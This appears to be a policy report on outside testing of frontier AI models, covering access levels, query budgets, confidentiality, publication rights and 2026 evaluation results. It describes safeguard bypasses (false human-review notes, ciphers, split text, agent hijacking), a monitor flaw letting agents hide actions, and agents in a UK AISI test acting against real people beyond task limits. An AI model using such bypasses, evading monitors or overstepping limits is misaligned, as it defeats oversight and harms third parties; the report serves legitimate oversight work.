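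Interviews with employees can reveal problems that nobody thought to document. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots". She was criticizing OpenAI's new program for outside assessors, none of whom can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

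Anthropic's arrangement is broader. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had company hardware, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. The architecture exception makes model internals harder to study, but it matters less for a review of monitoring.

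### Proposals for a minimum

Until 2024, outside audits of leading models had, as far as the public knew, relied on queries and limited documentation. The current debate over how much access is enough began that year, when Casper and colleagues argued that this "black-box" access was too little for a rigorous audit. Auditors cannot try every possible input, so they find only the problems they think to look for. They also cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw. Auditors with access to a model's internals can use automated attacks that search for weaknesses much more efficiently.

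In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the draft AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than directly accessing its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a better case for queries, treating them as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that query results show how the system would really behave and that the same method works on any model. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since queries can be necessary without being enough. It is also a useful warning against agreements that provide extensive documentation but little time with the model.

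In *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors still mostly had the same access as the public, apart from a few pilots. They want auditors to have access comparable to that of a company's trusted engineers.

In Europe, the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI; 2025) sets the most detailed terms. A signatory must bring in qualified independent evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed assessment, or an early search finds nobody suitable. It must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. The resources include enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, and engineering support to fix bugs that would lower a model's score. The signatory may not store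 or analyze the evaluators' inputs and outputs without their permission.

The Code's list of technical access covers activations, raw numerical outputs, written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards, but only "as appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether by best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. A company can therefore argue that evaluating its model did not require activations, and evaluators have no agreed standard for disputing this.

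Charnock and colleagues tried to supply one. They propose three access levels and match them to the three standards in the glossary:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, written reasoning, helpful-only versions, saved versions from during training, filters on or off | System prompt (the developer's standing instructions), outline of training topics, safeguards and their measured performance | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
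| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next words, filter responses | Also tool settings and detailed evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Also full access to activations and filters | Also detailed training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Step changes, or releases that depend on the results |

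They believe that signatories must provide at least AL1 and that developers are clearly able to provide AL2. They concede that others may read the Code differently.

The labels have not become standard either. Hurel and colleagues adopted the three levels a few months later but moved raw reasoning and the system prompt from AL1 to AL2. Two agreements that specify "AL1" could therefore differ on whether testers see any reasoning, so listing each item by name is safer.

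AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess the characteristics in question, as Charnock and colleagues quote it. This wording is weak because the parties must still agree on what is sufficient. The standard also recommends that evaluators be able to fine-tune a model whenever its users can, which is stronger because both sides can check what users can do. A government could write most of its own terms the same way, for example by requiring that testers get web browsing if customers will.

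For a model that may cross a danger threshold, something like AL2 with staff interviews seems a reasonable minimum. It covers most questions about capability and safeguards without relying on the least mature methods. AL3 makes sense if officials specifically suspect a backdoor or deliberate underperformance.

### Time, query limits and computing budget

Deep access is of little use if testers cannot run the model often enough, because many failures are rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p each time it attempts a certain kind of task. The probability that n attempts all go well is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of seeing at least one failure is:

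1 − (1 − p)^n

For 95% confidence, the number of attempts n must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), where p is the failure rate. With p = 0.1%, that comes to 2,994.2, so testers need 2,995 attempts. Even at that rate, a product that handled a million such tasks a day would fail about a thousand times a day.

A tight query limit quickly weakens the test:

| Attempts allowed | Chance of seeing a 0.1% failure | Failure rates that a clean result rules out, at 95% confidence |
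|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | Above 3.0% |
| 500 | 39% | Above 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 63% | Above 0.3% |
| 2,995 | 95% | Above 0.1% |

Testers who can make 100 attempts a day for five days will probably miss the failure. At that pace, they would need 30 days to make 2,995 attempts, which would cover only one kind of failure.

Quotas often count requests to the model rather than attempts at a task, and an agent may make dozens of requests per attempt. If each attempt takes 50 requests, a limit of 10,000 requests a day allows 200 attempts, so a run of 3,000 attempts takes 15 days. Such limits are common. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison, Google DeepMind and xAI gave outside evaluators higher quotas than customers had, while Z.ai set no limits.

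The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to fail. Real tests often break these assumptions. Suppose the model always fails in one of every thousand scenarios and never in the others. Testers who run 30 scenarios 100 times each have made 3,000 attempts but sampled only 30 scenarios, so their chance of finding the failure is about 3%. Testing more scenarios would help them far more than repeating the same ones. The formula also assumes that testers recognize failures and that the model fails as often under test as in use.

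Skilled red teamers can succeed in fewer attempts than the formula predicts because they notice half-successful attacks and improve them rather than sampling at random. Deeper access can also reduce the number of attempts. Testers who can see the model's word probabilities can calculate how likely a particular dangerous reply is without waiting for it to appear. This works well for short answers, but much less well for an agent that could do the same damage in thousands of different ways.

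The computing budget also limits what evaluators can test. OpenAI reports that on UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are mock networks for agents to attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. At 100 million tokens each, 2,995 attempts would use about 300 billion tokens. Few testers could afford that, so they have to choose between many attempts with small budgets and a few with large ones. An agreement should say who pays for the computing, since a free account with a small budget produces falsely reassuring scores.

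### A 30-day testing calendar

The 30 calendar days in the White House order include 20 to 22 weekdays, so a full window is just long enough for the 20 business days in the Code of Practice if it contains no public holidays.

The calendar below is one possible way to use the time. Its order largely follows *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are testing bodies from nine countries and the EU. In that guidance, evaluators define what they want to learn, choose tests, work out how to get the model's best performance, and then run and debug the tests. The guidance leaves out red teaming and tests of agents, so the calendar adds them.

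| Days | Work | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Agree the questions and choose the tests; rehearse on an older model | Accounts, quotas, documentation, a named contact |
| 1–3 | Confirm the version, tools and settings; repeat a few of the developer's own tests | Helpful-only and protected versions; internal results for comparison |
| 4–8 | Try different prompts, tools and budgets to find what brings out the model's best performance | Engineers who know the model |
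| 9–17 | Run the main capability tests; attack the safeguards in parallel; interview staff | Full quotas and computing power; access to staff and logs |
| 18–21 | Read transcripts, fix broken tests and run them again | Answers to questions about odd results |
| 22–25 | Repeat a fixed set of tests on the launch candidate | The launch candidate and a list of changes |
| 26–28 | Write up the results; let the developer check the facts | Corrections within two days |
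| 29–30 | Brief officials, including on what the team could not test | A decision-maker who can still change the release |

Testers should report any grave finding at once instead of waiting until day 29. The nine-day main run can include 2,995 attempts at one kind of task if the quota allows about 333 attempts a day, or roughly 16,650 requests a day at 50 requests per attempt. Officials can calculate the quota before they sign the agreement and include it in the terms.

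The plan leaves little room for delay. If the accounts do not work until day 6, the team is most likely to cut its rehearsal of prompts and tools, and later scores will understate what the model can do. With only a week, a team can run ready-made tests and look for obvious weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues think even three weeks usually leaves too little time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

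### Common faults

Developers keep changing a model until release, so testers may examine a version that never ships. ARC, the organization METR grew out of, tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes ARC's warning that, to judge the model reliably, it would need to experiment on the final version and do its own fine-tuning. In 2025 UK AISI received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Outside testers sent summaries of their early findings to Anthropic, which did its own comparisons of the snapshots and the final model. This is better than no comparison, but it leaves the company to decide whether the findings still apply.

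A longer testing period widens the gap between the version tested and the version released, because the model has more time to change. The remedy is to test both an early version and the final candidate. In the Future of Life Institute's *Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. An agreement can require this, give each version a unique label, and require the developer to disclose any change made after the last test.

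Evaluators make a different error when they lack the model's tools and surrounding software. An agent depends on the program that runs it, which gives it tools, stores its notes and retries failed steps. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its own cyber ranges when this program condensed earlier work and kept what the model still needed. Testers who left that feature out would have underestimated the model. OpenAI now asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its coding agent.

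Evaluators should be able to go beyond that baseline, because serious attackers build their own software. UK AISI did so in its attack on GPT-5.5, using Codex to write a program that saved a working bypass and reused it across requests. Under the Code of Practice's sensible test, evaluators should match both the tools that ordinary users will have and the skill of the attackers they are worried about.

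Late access is the easiest fault to document. Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report, and outside evaluators of the earlier Claude Sonnet 4 had about a week. Other companies gave longer access, according to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison. The longest continuous period was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. These figures are mostly self-reported, and because they are maximums, the typical evaluator may have had much less time.

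A government may get access to a model before launch but after the company has begun to rely on it. Outside tests of OpenAI's GPT-5 finished after broad internal deployment, while xAI said that it finished its own tests of Grok 4 before that stage. If a government worries about what agents may do inside the company, it should schedule its testing period before internal use begins.

Standing teams avoid much of the rush. Apollo's six assessors will work inside OpenAI for four months, long enough to learn the systems and follow up on what they find. A government that kept a few testers at each major developer could have its accounts, tools and contacts ready when the next model arrived, so it could spend the 30 days testing.

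## Confidentiality, independence and publication

Evaluators test a model by putting questions to it, and whoever runs the computers can usually see both the model and the questions. The developer does not want anyone to copy the model, and the government may have questions that it cannot show to people without a security clearance. Much of the bargaining over access is therefore about where the test takes place, who runs the computers and what the people involved may say afterwards.

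### What each side has to protect

Developers worry most that someone will steal a model's weights. A thief can run the model without its filters and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot switch the stolen copy off. Deep access also exposes training methods and results from unreleased models. A tester can remember these and take them to a competitor without copying any files.

Companies and evaluators can't simply leave trade secrets out of a test. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that disputes arise because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. Training data, for example, would help a competitor build a similar model, but it also lets an evaluator check whether the model was trained on dangerous biology.

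The government's secrets are mostly in the tests. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, testers need questions about the difficult parts of the design, along with the correct answers. The questions alone show which steps officials consider difficult. A cyber test may rely on a software flaw that nobody has fixed or a technique that an intelligence service still uses. The results are sensitive too, because a hostile government could use a list of the attacks a model can carry out to decide which model to steal. If the questions end up in a developer's training data, later scores will mean very little.

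### Where to run the tests

Testing on the developer's own systems protects the weights best. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks to attack the system that monitors its internal agents. The researchers were escorted on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Despite these restrictions, they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. But an escort probably makes employees less frank, and a government could not safely type classified questions into a company's machines.

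Evaluators can also test the model over a network from their own computers. The developer keeps the weights and the evaluator keeps the testing software, though the questions still pass through the developer's servers. The evaluator then needs good security of its own. On July 28, 2026, UK AISI's monitoring detected unusual data transfers during evaluations of OpenAI models. OpenAI reports that the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

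Nuclear questions and the most sensitive cyber tests are hard to handle outside a classified facility. The facility protects the questions, but the developer has to trust the government with a copy of the model or a connection to it. Any engineer who helps on site needs a clearance, which can take months to get. Testers may be able to tell the developer only that its model did something dangerous in a certain field, which makes the weakness hard to fix. The best remedy is to clear a few of the developer's engineers well before the model arrives, since there is no time to start the process within a 30-day window.

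Privacy-preserving methods try to let each side keep its secrets from the other. CAISI has worked on them with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for analyzing data without exposing it. One common design uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner cannot read:

1. The developer and the government agree on a testing program and on what it may output.
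2. The processor gives both sides cryptographic proof that it is running that program and nothing else.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the government sends in the encrypted questions.
4. The program runs the test inside the enclave and releases only the agreed output, such as a score.

Testing inside a secure enclave works much better for a fixed set of questions than for red teaming, in which a tester reads each answer before deciding what to try next. If the output is only a score, nobody can read the transcripts to find out whether a test was broken. The largest models also run on many processors, and the protection has to cover all of them and the connections between them. The developer and the tester still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken into enclaves before.

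Under all of these arrangements, testers can still remember what they saw. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR's embedded team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The company says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when a question requires them. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on different projects.

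A government needs similar barriers between its testers and the officials who buy, regulate or use AI models. It also needs a rule for testers who leave to join a developer. A long ban on such jobs would protect secrets but deter many of the people best qualified to do the testing.

### Who can test independently

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, became the director of CAISI. He had given up his Anthropic equity to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days. Tom's Hardware reports that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials thought the dispute was the real reason for his removal.

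Burns had given up his shares, which is the usual remedy for a financial conflict of interest. Friendships and loyalties are harder to deal with, and a director might be lenient with former colleagues, but Burns could have stayed out of decisions about Anthropic. If the government thought that inadequate, it needed a rule for former employees of every developer, and candidates needed to know the rule before they accepted.

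If CAISI banned anyone who has ever worked for a developer, it would be left with testers who know the models mainly from published papers. Few people have trained or closely studied a frontier model, and most of them learned how at the handful of companies that have such models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks for both expertise and independence. The expertise includes knowing how evaluations go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. Independence means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially. CAISI could reasonably apply that standard to its own staff and publish a list of the companies each person must stay away from.

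Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also been the center's acting director. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the center more money and influence. That may be true, but the public would benefit little from this influence if nobody could tell whether a finding came from the testers or from the White House.

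The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. The director has to consult other officials, but nobody outside the government checks the result. If the threshold is too high, a dangerous model could reach the trusted partners without early examination, and no outsider would be able to notice.

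The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centers to assess the evaluation standards. These research organizations work mainly for the government and include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services, divides the work in a similar way. An additional assessor takes time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centers already have contracts, secure facilities and technical staff.

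The centers would be independent of developers, since their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would be much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. Their existing relationships with the agencies, which the Federation counts as an advantage, would help with speed and secrecy. But a center that relies on the department for contracts may hesitate to say that the NSA has drawn the line in the wrong place. The proposal would work better if the assessors also reported to someone outside the department, such as the congressional intelligence committees.

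The Federation's other proposal is easier to adopt. Under it, NIST would consult the heads of the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that receive models early. The criteria would depend on an organization's function and would reveal nothing about how to hack a computer. A power company could then check whether it qualifies, and a company that officials had rejected for political reasons could cite the criteria to contest the decision.

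Private evaluators have their own conflicts of interest. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free access and computing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could probably do without the free computing, but it still needs the access, and the companies choose who gets it.

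### What the US government keeps from the public

On August 3, 2026, a White House official confirmed that the early-access framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is unclassified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026), but the White House did not publish it. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified.

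Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government soon handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration has nevertheless refused to produce key documents. As of early December, the public knows about the framework mainly through leaks.

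The Commerce Department took down its announcement of the May testing agreements within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). CAISI continued to publish some of its assessments until June. According to people familiar with the matter in the account carried by Hindustan Times, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then told it to stop while the government implemented the executive order. CAISI kept testing models for the government. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The framework was finished by then, but in November, months after the order's main deadline, the Associated Press reported that CAISI was still not publishing its research.

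There are good security reasons to keep parts of a government review secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could guide attackers to the software it breaks most easily, before the owners have fixed it. A developer that knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. These reasons apply to test questions, unpatched flaws and perhaps the threshold itself, but hardly to rules about who reviews a model, how long the review takes or how a company can challenge the result.

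Secrecy about the rules also has drawbacks. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead counsel in the case, calls it "fertile ground for corruption" and says it leads to mistakes that openness could prevent. The three companies that saw a draft also know more about the rules than their smaller competitors. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* compares the order with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where agencies use some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts can later review. The comparison is imperfect, because publishing the results of an AI safety test could help someone cause harm in a way that publishing a crash test does not. But it shows that a government can publish the rules of a safety review without publishing everything it learns from one.

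### What private evaluators may publish

While CAISI was silent, private evaluators were negotiating for the right to publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could say. On October 14, METR proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. The next day, Anthropic announced terms that met much of METR's proposal.

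Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides have defined in advance. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information, according to Infobae. Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators, and METR is so far the only one at the highest level.

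OpenAI's November 16 agreements with four assessors are narrower. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as promising model checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with researchers, depending on what each evaluation needs. According to OpenAI's announcement, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The blogger thezvi collected many of the detailed terms.

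| Evaluator and company | Subject | Particular terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No veto; redactions only in narrow, predefined categories |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Two reports; redactions may cover evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
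| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Within the program's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Will publish findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

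None of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments, the question that matters most to a regulator. METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey of misbehavior it had proposed. Chief executive Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but many safety researchers told Boise State Public Radio that the program falls far short of that. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet.

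Apollo's terms let OpenAI limit a report without vetoing it. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, risks security or would expose intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule keeps unconfirmed claims out of the reports, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish what employees tell it. Employees also have reason to be careful about what they share. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators,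 thezvi reports.

A right to disclose redactions is valuable even when the redactions are heavy. METR and Redwood had no such right in the summer pilot at OpenAI. They gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. METR had better terms when it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. That study was arranged separately from the embedded team's work. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. But METR could disclose this in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and list important evidence that it was unable to discuss.

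Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. Helping other companies go faster is a real safety concern, but withholding the details also protects Anthropic's lead, and a reader of the redacted report cannot tell whether a particular cut was made for safety or commercial reasons.

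METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of the difference between the versions because METR, an outside organization, had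 read both and was free to publish its conclusion.

CAISI could publish on similar terms without revealing any test questions. A short public report could name the model and version, give the dates and scope of the tests, and state the main conclusion. It could also include a redaction statement like the one in METR's report on rogue deployments at four companies, which said that no redacted information was important to the report's conclusions, except where noted. If a finding concerns a flaw that a software company still has to fix, a delay is reasonable, but it should have an end date. Developers replace their models every few months, so a report published a year late will probably describe a model that few people still use.

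## Running the tests and acting on the results

Once testers have their access and their security rules, the evaluation itself can begin. A complete one has six steps:

1. Choose the risks to test for.
2. Set a threshold for each risk, and decide what will happen if the model crosses it.
3. Measure what the model can do without safeguards and, separately, how hard the safeguards are to defeat.
4. Report flaws to the developer.
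5. Test again after the developer has fixed them.
6. Decide whether, when and to whom to release the model.

Government testers do most of this work, but in nearly every current arrangement the developer alone decides about the release.

### Choosing the risks and setting thresholds

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that governments have deep expertise in fields including cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling (working out who might attack and how). Once testers have picked a field, they have to turn a broad worry into a question that a test can answer, which can take months.

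UK AISI's hardest cyber test, Zero Energy, measures whether a model can find its own way through a well-defended company network. The institute's earlier mock networks contained a route that the designers had planted for the attacker to find. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the design. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defenses. The model starts on a connected computer with no login, and has to recover the scrambled password of the administrator who controls the research department's systems. The network took five months to build, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

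Testers should choose the tests and the threshold before they see any scores, because the choice of tests can change the conclusion. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI had committed in advance to nine benchmarks in five fields, and on those V4 was about eight months behind.

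CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing. The method gives each model a capability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the odds of a correct answer are e^(θ − δ). On the scale CAISI published, each additional 200 points triples the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any question were about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). It would correctly answer about 93% of the questions on which V4 had an even chance.

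V4's results varied considerably between tests, which a single number doesn't show. V4 roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on several public science and mathematics tests, but scored 44% against 60% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, and 32% against 46% on hacking challenges. Private questions are harder to train for, which may explain part of the gap. If evaluators commit to a set of tests in advance, they can't pick the flattering ones afterwards, but the set they choose may still happen to suit American models.

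A threshold also has to specify the number of attempts. Suppose officials decide to require stronger safeguards for any model that can take over a mock network 30% of the time, and they give each model 10 attempts. If they act only after three or more successes, they will fail to act 38% of the time on a model whose true success rate is 30%. If they act after one or more successes, they will fail to act on such a model only 3% of the time, but they will also require stronger safeguards for about two-thirds of models whose true rate is 10%. Officials have to choose between these errors, and they will choose more honestly if they do so before they know which company's model is affected.

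Published thresholds are often too vague to act on. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of Anthropic's November 2026 safety documentation, thezvi asks what biology or cyber results would have changed the company's mind. UK AISI publicly predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but a forecast doesn't specify what to do if it turns out wrong.

### Testing capability and safeguards separately

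Officials need test results both with and without safeguards, because a highly capable model with strong safeguards may be less dangerous to release than a weaker model that anyone can jailbreak.

Zero Energy provides only part of the evidence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that testers had disabled the cyber safeguards, so the scores do not reflect what the public can do with these models. OpenAI's own safety documentation, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks and that the company adjusted their refusals in response.

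Testers can measure a safeguard by how long skilled people need to defeat it. A universal jailbreak is one that works across many kinds of forbidden request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time UK AISI's red teamers took to find one rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase, but the institute could still get around the safeguards of every system it tested. This measure also depends on the attackers' skill and tools, so an improved safeguard can look unchanged if the team has built better tools since its last test.

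The tests themselves can cause harm. In July 2026, agents in a UK AISI evaluation took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes three changes that other testers could copy. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, software will monitor runs as they happen, and extra checks will confirm that the model can solve the task by the intended route. These checks matter because some prompts had wrongly led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the task's limits.

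UK AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, but made another setup error. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a misconfiguration gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the researchers had intended. A sensible rehearsal before testing a model would include a person who tries to cheat.

### Reporting flaws and retesting the fixes

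The best-documented cases of government testers improving a product come from 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and acts for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that it at first thought nobody could exploit. Its testers then combined them with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

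CAISI found these flaws by attacking the released product, although the case is often taken as a success for testing before release. Early access had helped its team learn how the system worked, but customers could have been exposed to the flaws for a time, and a government that stopped testing on launch day would have missed them.

UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards started earlier in development. From May 2025, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. This continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met roughly once a week. The institute filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to change its product's engineering, correct how it enforced its rules, and retrain the classifiers that detect dangerous requests.

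By the end, UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. The testers had switched off the banning system and could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models, so they found some flaws that an outsider would have struggled to find. These advantages also make it hard to say how much safer the model became for ordinary users.

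Both institutes tested several versions of the classifiers that Anthropic uses to protect Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after deployment. They got past early versions by adding notes that falsely claimed a human had reviewed the content. They also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked harmless. Anthropic patched the false-review weakness, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak because a patch would have stopped only that exploit.

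Retesting should include variations on the original attack. The government testers built an automated system that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked universally. If testers only repeat the exact wording in a report, a developer that has blocked just that wording will do well, even though it would do badly against such a system.

Both companies published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and both had reason to present the partnerships favorably. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* endorsed the accounts, so the fixes are unlikely to be exaggerated in any important way. The cases may still not be typical, because companies are more willing to publicize a flaw they have fixed than one they haven't.

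### What the published tests of 2026 found

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 but has published few of them, so the public evidence about unreleased models comes mainly from UK AISI. The UK institute's clearest numbers are about hacking.

In April the AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges, which no model could complete a year earlier. These challenges test isolated skills, so the institute also tested a whole attack on a mock company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, and completed an average of 22 steps across all its attempts, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a multi-step attack of this kind.

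| Model | Mock network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs; median 42.6 hours and $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12; median 15.4 hours and $168 |

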